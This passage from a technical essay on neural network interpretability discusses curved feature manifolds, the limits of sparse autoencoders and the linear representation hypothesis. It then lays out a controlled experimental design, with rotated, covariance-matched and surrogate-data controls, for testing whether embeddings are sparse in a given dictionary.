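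The step-like output is the weaker part of this evidence. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the steps come partly from the scores of the weekday names themselves, and that nobody fully understands why some regions of activation space are insensitive. The time-of-day result is stronger because it comes from testing the most natural interpretation of the gaps.

If the days are seven discrete states, a dictionary with one atom per day can represent each day with a single active atom (k = 1), and "Tuesday" is a reasonable feature. The circle would then resemble the pentagon in Elhage and colleagues' toy network, where one-dimensional features that rarely occur together share a plane. Seven exact points would also be reducible under the strict definition, because a line through two corners of a heptagon contains two sevenths of the points. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found in *From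 Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that correlations in the data can produce cyclic arrangements, so the days' calendar order could come from the text.

### A curve for counting characters

Weekdays are a poor test of continuity because there are only seven of them. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied a quantity with many more values, the number of characters already in the current line. A language model has to track this count to predict line breaks in fixed-width text. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged Claude 3.5 Haiku's layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150.

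The 150 averages trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variance. Replacing the activation's component in those six dimensions with the average for another count changed the model's line-break predictions. Removing the subspace harmed predictions mainly where a line break came next. Probes for the exact count were typically off by five characters, which suggests that neighbouring counts overlap instead of forming separate states.

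Ten atoms in a dictionary of 10 million covered this curve. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and two or three were active at a time. This is the 12-atom example in a real model, and the code is sparse and nearly exact. The ten atoms also recurred in dictionaries of other sizes, though some split, so even reproducible atoms may be pieces of a larger feature.

Gurnee and colleagues regard the atoms and the curve as two valid descriptions, but they say the atoms impose a "complexity tax". For example, the model represents the character count and the line width on separate curves and compares them to detect the end of a line. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, rotates one curve onto the other with a small offset. Matching points on the two curves have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before the rotation and nearly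 1 after it. The same operation described in terms of atoms is a long list of interactions between pairs of atoms.

A linear probe recovered the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the vectors for the counts do not lie along one line. Placing 150 distinguishable counts on a line would require some very long vectors, and giving each count a direction perpendicular to the others would take 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions keeps the vectors at similar lengths and still separates distant counts.

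*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives a related reason for the bending, which is that extra dimensions let the next layer compute more functions in a single linear step. On a flat circle of months, a linear function rises and falls once per turn, so a threshold can select a run of neighbouring months but not the four months with 30 days. The paper reports that the circles for days and months in Mistral 7B bend through a third dimension, which earlier two-dimensional plots had hidden.

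Suppose a feature's values are represented by unit vectors along a curve, and the cosine between two nearby values at distance d is about 1 − c·d², with the same constant c everywhere. Since ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2u·v for unit vectors u and v, the vectors for those two values are about √(2c)·d apart. Adding up many small steps makes length along the curve proportional to distance in the feature, however much the curve bends. In GPT-2, the order of the twentieth-century years along their curve matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99.

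### What autoencoders do with curves

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs capture such manifolds, meaning smooth curves, surfaces or their higher-dimensional equivalents. An SAE captures a manifold if a small fixed group of atoms, no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, reconstructs every point on it. It tiles the manifold if different atoms cover different parts.

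They prove that capture follows from low reconstruction error if a suitable group of atoms exists and the dictionary's coherence is below 1/(2k − 1), where k is the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. This is Donoho and Elad's condition in another form. For a curve that occupies six dimensions, it means that no two atoms in the dictionary can have a cosine above 0.09. The proof also assumes an ideal method for finding codes instead of an SAE's encoder. If weights must be non-negative, two atoms can reach only the wedge between them, so they cannot capture a circle centred on the origin.

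In a synthetic test with 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions, capture was best with about four active atoms. The researchers then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None captured the manifolds compactly, and reconstruction of a manifold kept improving well past the number of atoms needed to match its dimensions. In the case of calendar years, many atoms responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

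Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling explains why different training runs produce different atoms. This is plausible for curves, but it doesn't show how many of the unmatched atoms belong to a curve.

### What survives if the curve lies in a subspace

A circular feature can still count as linear, because a circle lies in a plane and a plane is a linear subspace. Engels and colleagues describe their features as linear in this sense, and they changed their paper's title from "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear" to "Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear". These features also fit Olah's definition, which lets a feature occupy several dimensions. A representation can still be a sum of one vector per active feature, and probes can still read the coordinates in each subspace.

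But this weaker version gives up much of what made directions useful:

- A linear function no longer reads the feature itself. If θ runs from −180° to 180°, the best linear function of cos θ and sin θ explains only 61% of its variance.
- Adding a fixed vector no longer changes the feature by a fixed amount. With the days spaced evenly and Monday at 0°, adding "Tuesday minus Monday" to Thursday gives a vector at 136°. This lies between Wednesday at 103° and Thursday at 154°, and not at Friday's 206°. A rotation would work, but it is not a shift along a direction.
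- The claim is harder to refute. Seven averages always fit in six dimensions after centring, so finding a subspace for the weekdays means little unless it is much smaller than that.

Some representations violate even the weaker version of the hypothesis. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, to repeat up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest networks stored each token's position in the length of its vector, which the researchers call an onion representation.

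As a simplified example, suppose the first token has scale 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. The sequence b, d, b becomes 1.01·b + 0.1·d. The network outputs the largest term, subtracts it, and repeats. For three-token sequences containing only b and d, the weight on b ranges from 0 to 1.11. In increasing order, its eight possible values alternate between sequences without b in third place and sequences with it. No single threshold separates the two groups, so a linear probe for b in third place fails, even though the vector is a sum of a few token directions. All three positions share the same subspace.

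Csordás and colleagues tested three accounts by editing the stored sequence and checking whether the network then repeated the edited version:

| Share of successful edits, by hidden size | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| One subspace per pair of neighbouring tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
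| Token vectors scaled by position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The last method also works on large networks that do have separate subspaces, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion code. The main evidence for an onion code in the small networks is that both subspace methods failed, as did probes that read all positions at once. A probe that removes one token at a time recovered nearly everything.

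This is a counterexample to the strong hypothesis, as Csordás and colleagues said. They did not test transformers, and they note that such a code suits reading a sequence in order but not looking up arbitrary items. According to Engels and colleagues, the debate that included both papers led researchers to separate the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that representations are sparse sums.

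### Counting groups of atoms

The natural repair is to count active features instead of active atoms. Engels and colleagues propose that a representation is

f(x) = V₁z₁(x) + V₂z₂(x) + … + V_M z_M(x),

where the few columns of Vᵢ span the subspace of feature i and zᵢ(x) is a short list of coordinates. They require the features to be irreducible and the subspaces to be nearly perpendicular. The representation is sparse over groups if most of these lists consist entirely of zeros. When every list has one entry, this is the ordinary sum claim with a sparse code.

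To learn such a code, one can penalize the sum of the lengths ‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖ + … instead of the sum of all absolute weights (the L1 penalty). For a unit circle coded with two perpendicular atoms and weights of either sign, the L1 penalty is 1 at 0° and 1.41 at 45°, so it is lowest along the atoms. The length is 1 at both points, so the group penalty is the same in every direction within the plane, and the circle adds only one term to the sum. Different runs should then agree on the plane but not on the atoms within it, which would fit the finding of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*.

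Sparsity depends on the sizes of the active groups as well as their number. If one group had as many dimensions as the whole space, it could describe any representation by itself. Twenty active six-dimensional features require 120 coordinates, which is not sparse in a 512-dimensional space by the standard applied to atoms.

Researchers also have to find which atoms belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms by the cosines between them, but atoms that cover distant parts of a curve may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine atoms, three each for colours, days and temperature. Measures of which atoms are often or rarely active together separated the three groups, but cosines did not. When the researchers applied one of these measures to a whole SAE, they also found a group for uncertainty in scientific measurements that nobody had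 looked for. Nine atoms are a small test, and Bhalla and colleagues call grouping atoms after training a workaround.

Sparsity can also have a group structure across neighbouring representations. A vision model computes one vector per image patch, and an ordinary SAE sums its penalty over the patches. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) points out that shuffling the patches leaves this objective unchanged. Although a lawn or a ceiling covers many adjacent patches, using this objective amounts to assuming that each patch's atoms are selected independently, an assumption that isn't part of the linear representation hypothesis.

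Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits each code into a part that should resemble the neighbouring codes and a part for local detail. On synthetic data with known atoms, it recovered concepts better than a standard TopK SAE in all 300 matched runs, and better than a ReLU SAE in about 86%. On DINOv2 activations, the researchers measured the accuracy of the best atom for each labeled class relative to that of a linear probe. With TopK, Spatial-SAE raised this score from 57.5 to 65.4. It also raised a measure of how consistently codes follow the regions of an image from 15.5 to 25.9. The accuracy comparison is better evidence, because the training objective already rewards similar codes in neighbouring patches.

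Reconstruction became worse, mostly in fine spatial detail.

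## Designing a test of sparsity

We need an experiment whose result could count against the claim "these embeddings are sparse in this dictionary", whether the claim is about single atoms or groups. The design below has six steps and again uses the example of a dictionary of 15,000 words in 512 dimensions, but the same steps work for a language model's vocabulary directions.

### Fix the dictionary, the solver and the error measure

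We should choose the dictionary before looking at the embeddings we test it on. *Testing Sparsity over Known and Unknown Bases* (2016), a theoretical paper, describes the extreme case, in which we have a single vector and can choose any dictionary. The vector can then be its own atom, so it always has a code with k = 1. Trying twenty word lists and reporting the best one is a milder form of the same mistake. If the word list needs tuning, we should tune it on separate embeddings.

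An extension of the J-lens has an open dictionary of this kind. In the J-space study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to propose a few free-form phrases for each activation, rewarding it when the directions for those phrases reconstructed the activation well. The phrases explained 31% of the variance on average, compared with at most 10% for the J-lens directions. But the number of possible phrases is almost unlimited, so a fair control would need a similarly large set of meaningless directions.

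The two percentages also use different error measures, because the 31% refers to whitened activations, in which every axis counts equally. If the data have two axes with variances 9 and 1, a code that reproduces the first axis exactly and ignores the second explains 90% of the ordinary variance but 50% of the whitened variance.

A few enormous values can distort the measure even more. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports how much of the total variance SAEs for GPT-2 explain and, separately, how much of what it calls content. With k = 64, a standard SAE explained 99.3% of the total variance but 85% of the content. Another SAE, with an average of only 0.05 active latents per input, explained 95% of the total variance and none of the content. We should therefore decide in advance how to treat such values, whether to subtract the average embedding, and whether to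 rescale every embedding to length 1.

The experimenter also has to choose solver settings, such as whether to allow negative weights and whether to refit the weights after selecting the atoms. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights in SpLiCE, the reconstruction's cosine similarity to the original embedding rose slightly, but the selected words matched human captions less well. Either choice is defensible, as long as the controls use the same one.

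### Measure the whole curve

We need to plot explained variance against k to see how quickly it rises and whether it levels off. The value at a single k is not very informative, because every dictionary that spans the space eventually reaches 100%. If embeddings are sums of five atoms plus a little noise, the curve should rise steeply up to k = 5 and then almost flatten. The curve for a dense embedding has no such bend.

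Researchers often choose k for reasons other than the sparsity of the embeddings. Bhalla and colleagues motivate their short codes partly with findings that people best understand explanations with fewer than 32 concepts, and describe objects with up to 20 properties. These findings are good reasons to show a reader 20 words, but they aren't evidence of how many words an embedding contains.

The error measure also affects the shape of the curve. In the GPT-2 experiments, the explained share of the content rose from 82% to 85% and then 89% as k increased from 32 to 64 and then 128. The explained share of the total variance rose only from 99.2% to 99.3% and then 99.5%, which on its own would suggest that 32 latents are enough.

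### Five atoms in one dictionary, hundreds in another

Suppose a network represents 512 features along 512 perpendicular directions. Each input activates five features at random, each with a weight of 1 or −1, and there is no noise. We build our dictionary by applying a random rotation to the true directions, so its atoms are also perpendicular.

Each embedding has squared length 5. Its weight on an atom of the rotated dictionary is the sum of five small random numbers, which is roughly normal with variance 5/512. All 512 weights are therefore non-zero, and none stands out much. Because the atoms are perpendicular, the best code with k atoms simply keeps the k largest weights:

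| k | Explained in the true dictionary | Explained in the rotated copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 100% | 8% |
| 20 | 100% | 23% |
| 100 | 100% | 64% |
| 228 | 100% | 90% |
| 512 | 100% | 100% |

The embeddings in the rotated copy are exactly 5-sparse in another dictionary, but a researcher with only that copy would find that reproducing 90% of the variance takes 228 atoms, and might conclude that the embeddings are dense. The linear representation hypothesis also holds, since every embedding is a sum of feature directions and a dot product reads each feature without error. Failing a sparsity test in one dictionary therefore does not rule out linearity or sparsity in another dictionary.

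This situation could easily arise in practice. Klindt and colleagues argue that training makes a network recover the underlying features only up to a linear transformation, and that sparse coding then has to undo the mixing. Their argument doesn't imply that the mixed directions match a list of words.

A test of linearity should not depend on a dictionary, so that rotating the dictionary can't change the result. Klindt and colleagues added an image network's representations of two pictures, such as an elephant and a pink ball, and measured how similar the sum was to the representation of a picture showing both. Their baseline was the similarity between the two separate representations. Over ten examples, the sum clearly beat this baseline (p < 10⁻⁵), while adding the pixels did not (p ≈ 0.88).

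### Run four controls

A control repeats the analysis after removing the structure we want to test for. A difference between the original and control results rules out more alternative explanations when the control keeps more of the other structure.

**Isotropic random atoms** match the word vectors only in number and dimension. If the words do better, their score does not come merely from having 15,000 atoms to choose from. A failure to do better is harder to interpret, because random atoms spread out evenly while words cluster. For example, if the 15,000 words formed 5,000 tight groups of three synonyms, they would cover the space about as well as 5,000 atoms. The best one would explain about 2.7% of a random vector's squared length, compared with 3.1% for the best of 15,000 isotropic atoms.

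Comparing the dictionary with **randomly rotated copies** of itself removes this disadvantage. Rotation preserves the cosines between atoms, and so their clusters and coherence, and changes only how the atoms relate to the embeddings. If the original scores better than its rotated copies, the arrangement of the atoms among themselves can't explain the difference. SpLiCE's reconstructions were often no better than those from isotropic atoms, but a rotated copy of its word dictionary might have done worse than both.

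**Covariance-matched atoms** test whether the dictionary does better only because it points towards the axes along which the embeddings vary most. This is the main doubt about the J-space result, and a rotation leaves it open. We draw the atoms from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the embeddings and scale them to length 1. If the dictionary outperforms them, we can rule out that explanation.

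Matching the covariance can make a control either harder or easier to beat. Korznikov and colleagues estimated the covariance from 100,000 tokens and found that matching it helped SAEs with random atoms. But for SAEs with random encoder vectors, it lowered explained variance from 0.48 to 0.11 in one layer of Gemma 2 2B. It is safest to run both versions of the control and compare the dictionary with whichever performs better.

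Covariance-matched atoms do not preserve the cosines between words, while a rotation does not preserve the alignment with the main axes. Neuroscientists face a similar trade-off. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* points out that traditional shuffles of brain recordings preserve either their dimensionality or their smoothness over time, but not both.

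We can make a control for a dictionary by reflecting it, which preserves the cosines between atoms and the size of each atom's component along each of the embeddings' main axes. We express the atoms in coordinates along these axes and, for each axis, reverse the sign of that coordinate in every atom with probability one half. On centred Gaussian data with the same main axes, the reflected dictionary and the original would give statistically identical results. The control is useless if the atoms lie along the main axes, because the reflection then changes only their signs.

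**Gaussian surrogate data** keep the real dictionary and replace the embeddings. We compute the embeddings' mean m and covariance Σ, find a matrix L with LLᵀ = Σ, and generate artificial embeddings

f* = m + Lg,

where g is a list of independent standard normal numbers. If we rescaled the real embeddings to length 1, we do the same to the artificial ones. The surrogates share the mean and all the pairwise correlations, but they have no sparse structure beyond what those correlations produce. If the solver needs fewer atoms for the real embeddings, correlations alone can't explain it.

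In the example with five active features, the surrogates would vary equally in all directions. Even the true dictionary would need about 228 atoms to explain 90% of their variance, compared with five for the real embeddings.

### What surrogate data can and cannot rule out

Surrogate data come from the study of time series. *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests* describes the standard procedure, which compares a measured series with random Gaussian series that have the same autocorrelations. It also proposes a more general version, in which the measurements may be a non-linear rescaling of a Gaussian series. This extension is useful for neurons with a ReLU activation function, whose outputs contain many zeros even if their inputs are dense Gaussian noise. For such a layer, the surrogates should match each neuron's distribution of values as well as the correlations between neurons.

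Neuroscientists also compare activity in populations of neurons with surrogate data. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* tested whether rotating patterns in brain activity were a real finding, using a method by Elsayed and Cunningham, who were concerned that almost any pattern can turn up by chance in data with enough dimensions. The method generates surrogates with the same means and correlations across time, neurons and conditions as the recordings. A pattern counts as new only if it is stronger in the recordings than in the surrogates.

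*Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* uses three kinds of surrogate data, all of which match the means of the original data. The first also matches the correlations across time, the second adds those across neurons, and the third adds those across stimuli. For embeddings, we could similarly match the mean, then the variance of each coordinate, then the full covariance, and see at which stage the gap between the real and surrogate embeddings closes. If the inputs are tokens from the same texts, their correlations across positions matter too.

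One surrogate data set is not enough, because its score varies by chance. *EEG-to-fMRI synthesis of task-evoked and spontaneous brain activity* (2025), which predicts brain scans from electrical recordings, generated 100 surrogates for each comparison. If the real data beat all 100, the p-value is about 0.01 (1/101).

The same study warns of false positives when the original data are not Gaussian or when their statistics change over time. Suppose the embeddings of English texts densely fill 50 perpendicular directions, and those of French texts fill another 50. The pooled covariance covers all 100 directions, so each surrogate needs 100 atoms along these axes, while each real embedding needs 50. The real data therefore look sparser than the surrogates, even though no embedding is sparse within its own language. Generating surrogates separately for each language would remove this difference.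 In general, if real embeddings look sparser than their surrogates, they have some structure that a single Gaussian lacks. The curve has to show whether that structure lets a few atoms represent each embedding.

Failing to beat them doesn't prove that the embeddings are dense either. *Review of Nonlinear Methods and Modelling* makes this point about time series and quotes Schreiber and Schmitz's description of surrogate testing as a search for "the least interesting explanation that cannot be ruled out". The test may be too weak to detect a sparse code.

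### Plant codes with a known answer

We can find out how weak the test is by planting sparse codes. We choose k atoms from the actual dictionary, sum them with random weights, add noise, and run the solver on the result. We then count how many of the planted atoms the solver selects and how many others it includes.

A real dictionary contains synonyms, unlike the dictionary of random atoms in Bruckstein and colleagues' simulation, so the solver may return "sofa" when we planted "couch". We should decide in advance whether this counts as a success, for example by accepting any word whose cosine with the planted one is at least 0.8.

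The test's noise level has to match that of the real data. Suppose twenty words explain 40% of an embedding's squared length. If the embedding is a sum of twenty equally strong, nearly perpendicular words plus noise, each word accounts for 2% of the squared length and has a cosine of about √0.02 ≈ 0.14 with the embedding. About ten of the other 14,980 words will have a higher cosine by chance, so many planted words will be hard to recover even with a good solver. If the twenty words made up 90% of the squared length, their cosines would be about 0.21, and almost certainly no other word would reach that by chance. A solver that recovers planted codes at 10% noise may therefore still fail at 60%.

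The planted codes should also resemble real ones. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that the features in their synthetic data occur independently, unlike those in real networks. For image embeddings, we could plant the words of actual captions, so that "beach" and "sand" often occur together.

We can also use planted codes to estimate how sparse the embeddings are. We plant codes with 5, 20, 80 and 320 atoms, plot a curve for each, and see which one the curve for the real embeddings resembles. If it follows the curve for 80 atoms, a report that twenty words describe an embedding would be misleading, even if those words did better than every control.

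### Perturb the input and the dictionary

A code describes a photograph's content poorly if it changes completely when we crop the photograph slightly. We can measure stability by comparing the atoms selected before and after a small change, such as cropping an image or paraphrasing a sentence. If two codes of twenty atoms share fifteen, they use 25 different atoms in total, so their overlap is 15/25 = 0.6. Two random choices of twenty atoms from 15,000 would share about 0.03 atoms on average, compared with the fifteen shared here.

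Chance overlap is too easy a baseline, though, because a small change to an embedding barely alters its dot product with any atom. Even a rotated dictionary can give stable codes, so we should compare the stability of the words' codes with the stability a rotated dictionary gives. We should also perturb embeddings built from known sparse codes to see how stable the codes of a truly sparse embedding would be at the same noise level.

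We should also perturb the dictionary. We could remove a random tenth of the words, or compute each word's embedding from a phrase such as "a photo of a horse" instead of "horse". If we delete "horse", its weight should move to words such as "mare", and the rest of the code should stay largely unchanged.

As a related check, Gurnee and colleagues computed the J-lens in several ways, for example with attention patterns held fixed or with only later positions included. The versions were fairly consistent in recovering known intermediate concepts. This shows that the readout is robust, but not that the solver selects the same 25 directions each time.

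They also propose a distance between two dictionaries at a given k, based on how much their reconstruction errors differ on real activations. Two dictionaries can be close under this measure without sharing an atom, as with the twelve atoms on a circle and their rotated copy. Similar errors are therefore not evidence that the atoms are stable.

### Swap the code and the remainder

The last step tests whether the network uses the part of each embedding that the sparse code captures. We split each embedding into s, the reconstruction from its code, and r, the remainder. We then take two inputs with different correct outputs, swap their reconstructions, and check whether each new output is correct for the input that supplied s or the one that supplied r.

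If the code holds 10% of the variance and the remainder 90%, swapping the remainder makes a change about √9 = 3 times as long as swapping the code does. Rescaling both changes to the same length allows a fair comparison per unit of length, but exaggerates the code's role in normal operation. In the naming experiment on J-space, equal lengths magnified the J-space component nearly fourfold relative to the remainder, so its higher success rate doesn't measure how much each part contributes when nobody intervenes. It is best to report results both with and without rescaling.

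For embeddings like CLIP's, we should edit the original vector instead of its reconstruction to see whether the remainder still reveals what we deleted. As with the J-space, we should also measure an output other than the names of the atoms.

Removing the code can show which tasks depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position over a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on questions that require several reasoning steps fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and extracting answers from a passage was essentially unaffected. Whether the code or the remainder drives behaviour can thus depend on the task.

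Interventions need simple baselines as well as random ones. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026), researchers studied a network that receives a detection mask along with the pixels. When they displaced the mask, the network's readout collapsed. They trained 15 sparse dictionaries, built a steering vector from selected atoms of each, and tested how well it restored the readout. All 15 vectors beat random changes of the same length, which scored 13.4%. Some but not all also beat the plain difference between two average activations, and a dictionary's reconstruction quality did not predict whether its vector would.

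These interventions show whether a sparse code that has passed the other tests affects the network's behaviour. They do not measure sparsity, because a dense component can affect behaviour too.

### Which conclusions the results permit

| Outcome | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The dictionary does no better than its controls, and the solver also fails on planted codes | None; the test is too weak |
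| The dictionary does no better than its controls, but the solver recovers planted codes at the same noise level | The embeddings are probably not sparse in this dictionary at that k; they may be sparse in another, and linearity is untouched |
| The dictionary beats isotropic and rotated atoms, but not covariance-matched ones | The atoms may do well only because they point towards the main axes of variation |
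| The dictionary beats all the random atoms, but does equally well on Gaussian surrogates | Its score needs no structure beyond the embeddings' mean and correlations |
| The dictionary beats every control, but much of the variance stays unexplained | Part of each embedding may have a sparse code; the remainder could be sparse elsewhere or dense |
| The dictionary beats every control, the curve levels off at a small k with little error, and planted codes give a similar curve | The embeddings are approximately k-sparse in this dictionary |
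| The same, but the selected atoms change under small perturbations | A short code exists, but its individual atoms are not a reliable description |
| Swapping the code changes the output and swapping the remainder does not | The code captures what the network uses for this task, whether or not the whole embedding is sparse |
| Swapping the remainder changes the output and swapping the code does not | The code misses what the network uses for this task, even if it reconstructs well |

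Each of the three main studies with random controls carried out some of these steps. A dash means the step is not among the study's main experiments.

| Step | Bhalla and colleagues, SpLiCE | Gurnee and colleagues, J-space | Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary fixed in advance | yes | yes | no, learned |
| Curve over k | yes | used to find the occupancy; variance reported at one k per layer | yes, five values from 80 to 320 |
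| Isotropic atoms | yes | random directions of an unstated kind | yes |
| Rotated dictionary | – | – | – |
| Covariance-matched atoms | – | – | yes |
| Gaussian surrogate data | – | – | – |
| Planted codes | – | – | yes, for learned dictionaries |
| Stability of the selected atoms | – | lens varied, selected atoms not compared | – |
| Intervention | on the code only | on the code and the remainder | on the code only |

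Filling most of the gaps for fixed dictionaries would take little compute, because it requires no new training. SpLiCE's code is public, so one could run its solver with a rotated matrix of word embeddings, on surrogate image embeddings drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and on synthetic embeddings built from the words of real captions.
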